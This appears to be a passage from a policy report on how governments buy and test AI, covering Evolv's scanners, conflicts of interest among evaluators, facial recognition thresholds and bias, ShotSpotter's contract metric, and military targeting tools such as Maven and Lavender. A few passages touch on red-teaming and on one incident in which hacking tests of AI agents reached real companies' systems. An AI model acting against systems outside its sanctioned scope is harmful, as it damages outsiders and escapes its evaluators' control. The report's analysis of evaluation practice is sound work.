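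The FTC voted five to nothing to file a complaint against Evolv, which it did in November 2024. It alleged that Evolv had made misleading claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70%. The proposed settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance, including any test results. Evolv replied that the case concerned its past marketing language, not whether its scanners made people safer. Because the case settled, no court tested the allegations at trial.

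Many schools kept the scanners, according to Hunterbrook. The FTC noted that Evolv's contracts generally tied customers in for several years, and a school that had built its morning routine around the machines would have to replace them if it gave them up. Evolv has since named the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance as other testers, along with Metrix NDT, which it commissioned to run tests in 2024. Having several testers makes it harder for one edited report to mislead everyone. But the Metrix report is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and authorised customers have to request the homeland security laboratory and Safe Skies reports from those organisations.

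A buyer could have avoided much of the problem by asking in the contract for the evaluators' first draft as well as the final report, the number of trials behind each score, and the name of whoever paid for the evaluation.

### Evaluators that also sell AI

A company that the government pays to test AI can also have a conflict of interest if it sells the government other products. Scale AI is a clear example. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office chose Scale to develop a framework for testing language models for military use. Scale was already selling Donovan, an AI platform for defence and intelligence analysts. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale a leading role in Thunderforge, a project to build AI agents for military planning. Three months later Meta, which develops its own language models, bought 49% of the company.

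There is no public evidence that Scale skewed a test, but a company in its position could benefit from doing so, and even a small skew could change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark's author also trains models, and 10% of the test questions leak into the training data. If a model that would normally score 80% answers all the leaked questions correctly and still gets 80% of the rest, it scores 82% and beats a rival that scored 81% without leaked questions.

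The Pentagon still has good reason to hire such companies. People who build military AI know how it fails, and they may already have clearances and secure computers. A rule that excluded every firm with a commercial interest might leave the Pentagon with evaluators who had no experience with targeting systems. A narrower rule would let Scale write tests but stop it from competing for contracts awarded on the basis of those tests. Ordinary US procurement rules restrict contractors from evaluating their own products, but officials have to write that restriction into other transaction agreements themselves.

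Raft, a software company, sells a product for both building and testing AI models. ExecutiveBiz's *Raft Wins CDAO OTA for AI Mission System* reports that the product lets operators at US Central Command train, deploy and assess image-recognition models without data scientists. This could save weeks for a unit facing a new type of drone. But operators who label the training images will probably choose the test images too, and repeat their mistakes. If they label every tractor with a raised arm as a rocket launcher in both sets, the test will show high accuracy despite the error. The Pentagon could catch such errors without delaying deployment by sending a copy of each model to a separate tester after the unit has started using it.

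Evaluators can also cause harm. Irregular, a security company, tests advanced models for AI laboratories, including how well the models can hack. The targets in these hacking tests are supposed to be imitations, but in 2026 some of Irregular's tests reached the systems of real companies. Errors in a test of a capable agent can damage outsiders who never agreed to take part, rather than just producing a wrong score as they would in a written benchmark.

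The incidents matter to defence buyers because projects like MYSTIC DEPOT call for automated attacks on models, some of which will be agents with access to tools. Using a network with no outside connection reduces the danger, but an agent could still damage other systems on the same classified network. A buyer should check the evaluator's controls as carefully as the vendor's, and agree in advance who can stop a test and who pays for any damage. If something goes wrong, an outsider needs to investigate, because the evaluator and the laboratory that hired it both have a commercial reason to understate the failure.

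### Whether these tests measure safety

Some critics think that even an honest evaluator would often sell the wrong test. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its methods with weaker ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

The argument begins with how engineers decided what level of risk was acceptable from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, separated the technical experts' job of estimating how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm from society's job of deciding, through its elected institutions, how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then design a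 plant to stay below a stated limit, and regulators could check their work.

According to Khlaaf and West, nobody has set such limits for military AI, so the companies that build it choose their own. They give the example of safety cases. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. They say that AI laboratories use the term for documents that help to set that level, or that make undefined and unquantified claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe".

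They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which AI companies use to mean trying prompts until a model gives a harmful answer. In cybersecurity, it means a staged attack to find out whether an organisation can detect and respond to one. They contrast general benchmarks with aviation certification, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, not a generic vehicle. They see no reason to think that a model's score on puzzles predicts how well it will find targets.

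Numbers show the gap between the two approaches most clearly. Engineers use safety integrity levels to state how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. For each level, the table gives the maximum failure rate, as listed by Khlaaf and West, and the number of trials without failure that would give 95% confidence that the actual failure rate is lower.

| Safety integrity level | Maximum failure rate | Trials needed with no failures |
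|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The trials must resemble real use, so 30,000 puzzle questions would not help. At the higher levels, engineers rarely rely on trials alone. They also analyse how each part could fail and add independent protections. This is hard to do inside a neural network but possible around it. For example, a separate program could block any target recommendation within a set distance of a hospital.

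Evaluators can answer some of this criticism. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose approach Khlaaf and West criticise, has long said that it does not declare systems safe. It tests models' capabilities partly to find out whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, which a hazard analysis of one military product would not show. Evaluators can also point out that a traditional safety case needs a defined use, and a laboratory testing a general-purpose model before release does not know all its uses. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful, but they object to treating them as evidence that a system is safe for a specific military job.

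A vendor that offers a red-team report in support of a targeting tool has not shown how often the tool picks the wrong building. If a programme office accepts the report anyway, the next vendor has no reason to measure how often its own tool makes that mistake.

Khlaaf and West's remedy is less convincing for a buyer who has to decide soon. They want public bodies to agree on acceptable levels of risk, which they concede could take years or decades. In the meantime, soldiers would go on using existing methods, which also kill people by mistake. An obvious interim standard is that a new system must do better than the people who do the job today, but they reject human performance as a measure because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

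That is a reason to add requirements, but not to drop the comparison. An army choosing between an analyst alone and an analyst with a detector needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and the comparison of people, AI and mixed teams in the MYSTIC DEPOT request would supply that evidence. The army can also set a separate limit for failures that a person would almost never make, such as mistaking 50 similar roofs for missile sites in one afternoon. Setting that limit requires someone to list the hazards of the particular system, which is the established engineering work that Khlaaf and West want to protect.

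### New demand for audits

Governments are also creating demand for outside checks, though little of that demand covers the performance of military systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

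The arrangement affects defence because OpenAI, Google and xAI all supply models to the Pentagon. An auditor might find that a laboratory releases models without finishing its own tests, which a military customer would want to know. But the audit would cover the company's controls, not how a model performs inside Maven or on a drone. Palantir and Anduril, whose products are closer to combat, did not sign. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The government could reduce that risk cheaply by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their checks.

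California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a registry where AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a registry would have helped Evolv's customers if it had recorded complaints about the testing centre. It would have little direct effect on defence, because a state cannot dictate how the Pentagon tests its weapons. Military buyers could still benefit from consulting it before hiring an evaluator, although an auditor with a clean record on recruitment software may know nothing about radar.

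Britain is trying to increase the supply of evaluators. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes a voluntary code of ethics, work on the skills assessors need, and a fund for new testing methods. The policy covers the civilian economy and places no duty on weapons suppliers, but a larger pool of trained assessors would make it easier for vendors to supply the evidence the Ministry of Defence's teams request under JSP 936. Assessors would still need security clearance and realistic military data to work on the most sensitive systems, and only the ministry can arrange either.

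## How police and border agencies have traded accuracy against speed and cost

In 2024 British police chiefs had an independent laboratory's measurement of how often their face-search software was wrong, and for whom. Most buyers of AI lack such a measurement. The police chiefs made the system stricter, then reversed the change within weeks because officers were getting fewer leads. Police and border agencies in the United States have made similar choices, often with less information.

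### Face searches in Britain

British police compare images of unknown people, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec's software lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator checks the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests reports around 25,000 searches a month.

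The searches save time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. After searching images from CCTV, the force arrested one man within 48 hours of an attack on a woman. According to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a November 2026 statement from the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, the searches have also reduced the need to circulate people's pictures in media appeals.

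The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory to measure the software's errors. The testers added photographs of 401 volunteers to about 180,000 real custody pictures. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the collection, to count misses, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not, where any match was a false positive. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives the results at five thresholds.

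| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

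The groups refer to the person in the search image, but most of the people the software wrongly lists belong to the same group. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false positives about 100 times as often as searches for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). This ratio is imprecise because the figure for white women probably reflects only one or two errors. The ratio also shrinks at looser thresholds, although more people are affected. In 1,000 searches for each group, there would be about 99 false positives for Black women and one for white women at 0.8, compared with 716 and 149 at 0.7.

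The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the threshold they use, but the Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. On the laboratory's images, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the error rates are very unequal.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

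Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, citing police documents, that the police chiefs learned of the unequal error rates in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

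The inspectorate gives slightly different dates. It says the council told chief constables about the stricter setting in November 2024 and lowered it later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

A search can return a possible match either because the right person is in the database or because somebody else looks similar, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct matches the police lost. The table gives two invented cases, each with 1,000 searches, that fit the police figures.

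| | Few suspects in the database | Many suspects in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Searches where the right person is in the database | 150 | 500 |
| Lower threshold: searches that find the right person | 149 | 495 |
| Lower threshold: searches that find only wrong people | 411 | 65 |
| Higher threshold: searches that find the right person | 138 | 140 |
| Higher threshold: searches that find only wrong people | 2 | 0 |
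| Correct matches lost | 11 | 355 |

In the first case, the higher threshold removes 409 misleading results but misses 11 more suspects. In the second, it removes 65 misleading results but misses 355 more suspects, which would fully justify the forces' complaint.

Some evidence supports each case. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold missed only 8% of the people it should have found, much closer to the first case. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, so it contains more people who happen to look like the suspect. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred CCTV image may give the right person a low score. The laboratory warns that the best threshold can depend on image quality.

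The police could find out by running images from a few thousand solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many known offenders disappear from the results. The figures Wilding and Boffey quote are for all possible matches, right or wrong. Two years later, inspectors found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches. The council had therefore restored the leads without good evidence of how useful they were.

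### Who bore the errors

A false positive in this system wrongly matches the unknown person on CCTV footage to someone with a custody photograph, who may then become a suspect. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for burglary at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and that the burglary took place in a city he had never visited. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* says he is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police.

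The Home Office relies on human review to prevent such arrests. An operator and an investigator must each look at a match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and find other support before acting. If they do this every time, a low threshold mainly wastes officers' time. But the inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, so these shares are rough estimates.

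Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the required number and ten had done more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent no return or an incomplete one.

Nobody knows how many people the errors have harmed. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that count would not include anyone police questioned and released. When an MP asked for an estimate of misidentifications, the policing minister gave none in her written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), and referred to the inspection. The inspection later could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

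Outsiders learned of the problem late. The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of them that October, according to Jones. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard only in late November 2025, about a week before the public did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee the forces, said the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

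Responsibility was also divided. In *Police*, an answer by Jones (2025), the Home Office called itself the system's provider and the forces its users. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A single chief constable sets the threshold for every force, and Jones says the aim is to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. Officers who lose leads can complain directly to that chief constable, while people with custody photographs do not know what the threshold is.

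### A better algorithm

With any given algorithm, the threshold forces a choice between missed matches and false positives. A better algorithm can reduce both, and the Home Office has since bought one. According to a second Home Office summary, the department chose Idemia's software in an open competition that scored bidders' algorithms on their performance in the department's own tests. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software on the same images it had used for Cognitec's. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which Idemia's software found every listed volunteer and produced no false positives. With Cognitec's software, removing all the false positives had meant losing 8% of the correct matches.

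This supports the idea that vendors provide accurate software when a buyer scores accuracy, though face recognition has also improved generally since the police last updated Cognitec's algorithm in 2021. A perfect result on 401 people is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, and CCTV images will be harder to match. Differences between groups also return outside the best range of thresholds. At one very strict threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

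In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to keep to the unbiased settings. The Home Office had already said that it would recommend settings based on the tests, but that police forces could consider changing them as "a matter of operational policy". Police could therefore loosen the new system's settings, as they did with the old one. They would have less reason to do so if the new system performs as well in service as it did in the laboratory. The inspectorate wants the national system running by December 2027.

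### ShotSpotter in New York

New York's police department has used ShotSpotter since 2014. More than 2,000 acoustic sensors pick up sounds that may be gunfire, the vendor's staff review the recordings, and the department sends officers when the staff classify a sound as gunfire. The figures here come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* and mostly date from 2022 and 2023.

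When the department renewed the contract in 2021, it added a performance standard. ShotSpotter had to detect at least 90% of outdoor, unsilenced gunfire in each borough and locate it within 25 metres. The contract calculates the score as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

The formula counts every alert as a real shooting, so false positives raise the score. In February 2022 the vendor sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others, so it scored 78%. Another 165 false alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 90%.

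The audit contains no sign that the vendor exploited this. The vendor's staff dismissed most of the sounds they reviewed, and it missed the Manhattan target in eight months of 2022, which it could have avoided by sending more alerts. But the contract gave it no financial reason to limit false alarms. The vendor owed a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if it fell below 90% there for two months of a quarter, but it owed nothing for false alarms.

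The auditors looked instead at what officers found when they responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). If one officer answered each alert, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they did not confirm, or 3.5 hours for each confirmed shooting.

The police department objects to using confirmed shootings as the measure, because its figures record only what officers find at the scene and it says later evidence may confirm more. The vendor, now called SoundThinking, has long argued that a shot can leave no trace, for example when someone picks up the cartridge cases or fires a revolver, which does not eject them. The objection matters because ShotSpotter's precision that month could have been anywhere from 13%, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if they were all real shots.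 The department could narrow that range by recording later confirmations, but it had not done so.

The department also values speed. ShotSpotter may direct officers to a victim nobody has reported, and it locates gunfire more precisely than a caller can. The auditors found that officers reached its alerts 98 seconds sooner on average than they reached 911 calls about outdoor shots, compared with the five minutes claimed in public data. For someone bleeding heavily, 98 seconds could still matter. The three-year renewal cost $22 million, which works out at about $5,000 per shooting confirmed in June 2023, and 911 callers would have reported some of those shootings anyway.

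False alarms wasted officers' time. They may have harmed residents more, because police arrived expecting an armed person, and critics say this leads to over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. The comptroller concluded in 2024 that the department's data did not support renewing the contract, but the department renewed it that December for another three years.

A fairer standard would measure both missed gunshots and false alerts. The department could count misses by firing blanks at known places and times. It could estimate precision by using cameras and interviews to check a random sample of unconfirmed alerts thoroughly. The vendor would then gain nothing by sending doubtful alerts.

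### Live face recognition in Essex

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers on the spot. Police records make these systems look very good because misses usually go unnoticed, as they do with vehicle detectors. According to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. Few passers-by were wrongly flagged, but this figure does not show how many listed people the cameras missed.

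Essex Police also had an impressive record, with one false match in more than 383,000 attempts. But Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners had spotted a weakness in the force's impact assessment, which stated that a threshold of 0.6 or above would treat groups fairly. That figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC software, which other forces use. Essex had bought software from Corsight and used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the test could not show whether the Essex system was fair.

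Two later studies tested the right product, Corsight's software. The laboratory found that it detected 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one in 5,700 other people when the list held 18,000 images. Cutting the list to 1,800 images reduced false positives to one in 57,000, so a police force can improve accuracy by putting fewer people on its list. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used paid actors to test the system as Essex operated it, and found that it detected only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, with very few false positives.

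The two studies reached different conclusions about bias. In the laboratory, detection rates ranged from 94% for Black men to 86% for white men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A real gap of this kind would matter even with few false positives, because police would catch wanted people from one group more often than wanted people from another.

Essex Police's list of facial recognition deployments stopped on 26 August 2025. An ICO audit in November recorded that the force had paused deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks. Essex Police told Biometric Update (*UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*) that it was working with Corsight on the software and revising its own policies and procedures. It has since made changes and resumed deployments.

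Essex had advantages that the users of the national database lacked. It had commissioned studies of the system it used, and it could switch that system off without affecting any other force. Campaigners and the regulator were also scrutinising the force. Essex lost months of live searches during the pause, but the loss was small because the system missed half the people it was meant to find. Fixing accuracy could also bring the police more leads, which made the decision easier than the one about the national database, where officers saw the stricter threshold only as a loss.

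### Detroit and the limits of a disclaimer

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after a face search wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

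Face searches by Detroit police fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. The settlement limited what officers could do with a weak match, so they had less reason to run a search in a doubtful case, but it did not make the software more accurate. As with the British figures, the fall does not show what the police lost by searching less. Officers may have dropped mostly hopeless searches, or some that would have found the offender. Comparing how many cases with similar evidence they solved before and after the settlement would help show which happened.

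In the Williams case, the state police had warned officers in capital letters on the match report that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Vendors give similar warnings. Clearview AI, which searches faces collected from the internet, has warned on its results that they are "indicative and not definitive" and that it does not guarantee their accuracy.

These disclaimers are true, and an officer who follows them will avoid most wrongful arrests. They also let a vendor sell leads without promising how often they will be right, and blame the officer who ignored the notice if police arrest the wrong person. A contract that set a maximum false-positive rate and made the vendor pay for exceeding it would give the vendor a reason to improve the product. The Detroit settlement gave the buyer a similar incentive by turning optional advice to officers into a rule that a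 court could enforce.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to photograph a person in the street and compare the face with government records. Officers get an answer in seconds instead of taking the person to an office, and a correct match can quickly free someone who is in the country legally.

The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses for 2025, published in January 2026, lists NEC as the app's vendor and May 2025 as the month when both Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it. Both agencies classed the app as "high-impact". White House rules require an agency to complete an impact assessment before it uses such a system, but ICE reported that its assessment and monitoring procedures were still in progress, months after officers had started using the app. CBP said that its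 monitoring was sufficient.

NEC's algorithms have done well in laboratories, and the app may have passed technical tests that the government has not published. But a laboratory result for one NEC product would not show how this app performs on a moving person in poor light, just as NEC's results did not validate the software in Essex. The news site 404 Media reported that the app gave two different names for the same woman. One case does not establish an error rate, but a field trial should measure how often such faults occur.

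The harm from each error depends on what officers do next. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" finding about a person's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. If officers do this, they lack the safeguard that British police rely on, and a false positive could lead directly to detention.

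### Who saw the errors, who paid, and who could act

| System | Who saw the error data | Who paid for errors | Who could change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | Home Office and police chiefs from 2024, the regulator and public from late 2025 | People with custody photographs, and officers who followed false leads | One chief constable, for all forces |
| ShotSpotter | Vendor and police, then the public through the audit | Officers and residents; the vendor paid only for misses | Mainly the vendor, whose staff decided which sounds became alerts |
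| Essex | The force and its testers, then the regulator | Any passers-by wrongly stopped, and the force during its pause | The force |
| Detroit | Police, then a court through the lawsuit | Williams, then the city | Police, but the settlement restricted what they could do with a match |
| Mobile Fortify | Possibly the agencies; they have published no field error rate | People whom officers stop | Not public |

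Good error data did not by itself lead a buyer to choose accuracy. The users of the Police National Database had the most detailed measurements of the five, and they went back to the less accurate setting. The chief constable who set the threshold heard from officers who wanted leads, while the people harmed by false positives had no part in the decision. In Detroit and Essex, the buyer itself faced consequences. Detroit reached a settlement, and Essex received embarrassing test results.

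Two cases are too few to show that lawsuits or audits generally work, and both came late. Williams waited more than four years for his settlement. A cheaper check would be to require anyone who changes a threshold to first publish estimates of how many correct matches and false positives the change will add or remove, broken down by group. The police chiefs could still have chosen the lower setting in 2024, but they would have had to show that the leads were worth the errors.

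## How armed forces have traded accuracy against speed in decision-support systems

Like police face searches, targeting software can produce leads faster than people can check them. The people harmed by a wrong lead have even less say over the software's settings than those harmed by a police search, since they usually live in the country under attack.

### From sensor data to a recommendation

A targeting system starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like vehicles, buildings or launchers. The system combines these detections with older records, such as a database entry that lists a compound as a barracks. It then ranks the possible targets and may suggest a weapon for each. Staff check the recommendations, and a commander approves or rejects each one.

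According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Palantir's Maven Smart System takes in data from more than 150 sources. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which aircraft or gun should attack, and with what munition.

| Step | Example of an error | Would a reviewer notice? |
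|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Netting hides a rocket launcher | No, because nothing appears on the screen |
| Recognising objects | The software labels a tractor as a launcher | Probably, if they open the image |
| Combining with records | An old entry lists a school as a barracks | Only if they consult a newer source |
| Ranking | An empty depot appears above a launcher about to fire | Seldom, because people start at the top |
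| Choosing a weapon | The warhead is too large for the street | Yes, if the map shows the neighbours |

Errors from different steps accumulate. If the software recognises 95% of objects correctly and 95% of the records are up to date, both are right only about 90% of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, point out that commanders using decision-support systems choose among options that software has already filtered. They also argue that competition with other states makes armed forces less patient with careful evaluation. Their essay includes no measurements, but the table shows why filtering matters, since a reviewer who can reject bad recommendations still cannot choose a good one that was never shown.

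### What faster output does to human review

Suppose a system makes 500 recommendations a day at 90% precision, so 50 are wrong. Five reviewers working eight hours each have 40 hours in total, or 4.8 minutes per recommendation. The next table varies the number of recommendations per day but keeps five reviewers. The share of errors they catch is an assumption.

| | 100 a day | 500 a day | 1,000 a day |
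|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Time for each item | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 1 | 25 | 70 |
| Correct recommendations approved | 90 | 450 | 900 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 items a day gives the commander ten times as many correct targets and 70 times as many wrong ones, although the software is no less accurate. The army would need 25 reviewers to spend the full 24 minutes on each of 500 items a day, which would offset part of its staff savings.

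The army could instead review the riskiest cases more slowly. If 50 of the 500 recommendations were near civilians, reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each of those and still have 2.7 minutes for each of the others. This works only if the system has accurate data on where the civilians are.

### Project Maven

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it achieved targeting output comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A 2024 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reported this result from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The comparison does not cover accuracy.

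The accuracy figures usually quoted for Maven come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. It said that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in snow. Both the software and the Pentagon's use of it have changed a great deal since. Livingstone (2026) still cited the figure of roughly 60% in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, and there appears to be no newer public figure.

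Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still be worth having because it can check more footage. Suppose a day's footage shows 1,000 tanks and the analysts have time to watch a tenth of it. If they recognise 84% of the tanks they see, they would find about 84, whereas software that checks all the footage and recognises 60% would find 600. However, neither percentage measures how often Maven mistakes something else for a tank, which commanders need to know before they attack.

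Since 2024 the Pentagon has expanded Maven quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the May 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five regional and functional commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. The order was due to take effect by the end of September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences from 1 October.

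*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. The officials reported usage and output, the kinds of measure Hegseth had asked for in January, but gave no error rate. If 99% of those strikes hit what the military meant to hit, about 130 did not, and at 95% the number would be 650.

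Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the Pentagon's imagery agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, twenty reviewers would each have 72 seconds per recommendation, though no unit is known to have worked at that pace. According to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted, Whitworth also said Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. It is unclear whether that happened on time.

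### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public knowledge of Israel's Lavender system comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Yuval Abraham interviewed them for *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They described events in the first months of the Gaza war.

According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. The army approved wide use after intelligence staff checked several hundred of these cases by hand and judged about 90% correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Some errors arose because a civilian shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

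If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a single early check by the army's own staff, and lowering the threshold later would have added more false positives. The 20-second check could not have corrected most of these errors, because confirming that someone is a man does not show that he is a fighter.

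The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim, saying they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal rules. The two accounts differ on how much checking took place. Records of how long analysts spent on each case and how often they rejected one could settle this, but the IDF have not released any.

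There is better evidence for the speed of the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, rather than people, as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said on the record in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel had produced 100 in a day, but he gave no error rate.

The Israeli army reportedly built Lavender itself, so a vendor's desire for sales does not explain how the army used it. If the officers are right, commanders who wanted more targets accepted a known error rate and shortened the review. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit over the mass surveillance of phone calls, not Lavender. No independent audit of Lavender's accuracy appears to have been published.

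### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 150, and Bloomberg reported that 123 of the dead were children. By late October, no published official inquiry had established that a decision-support system played a role in the strike.

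The Pentagon investigated the Iran school strike but did not release its findings, although members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), a partisan account of a Bloomberg story, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

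The public details of the inquiry come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account. The officials said some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed outdated imagery and cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians.

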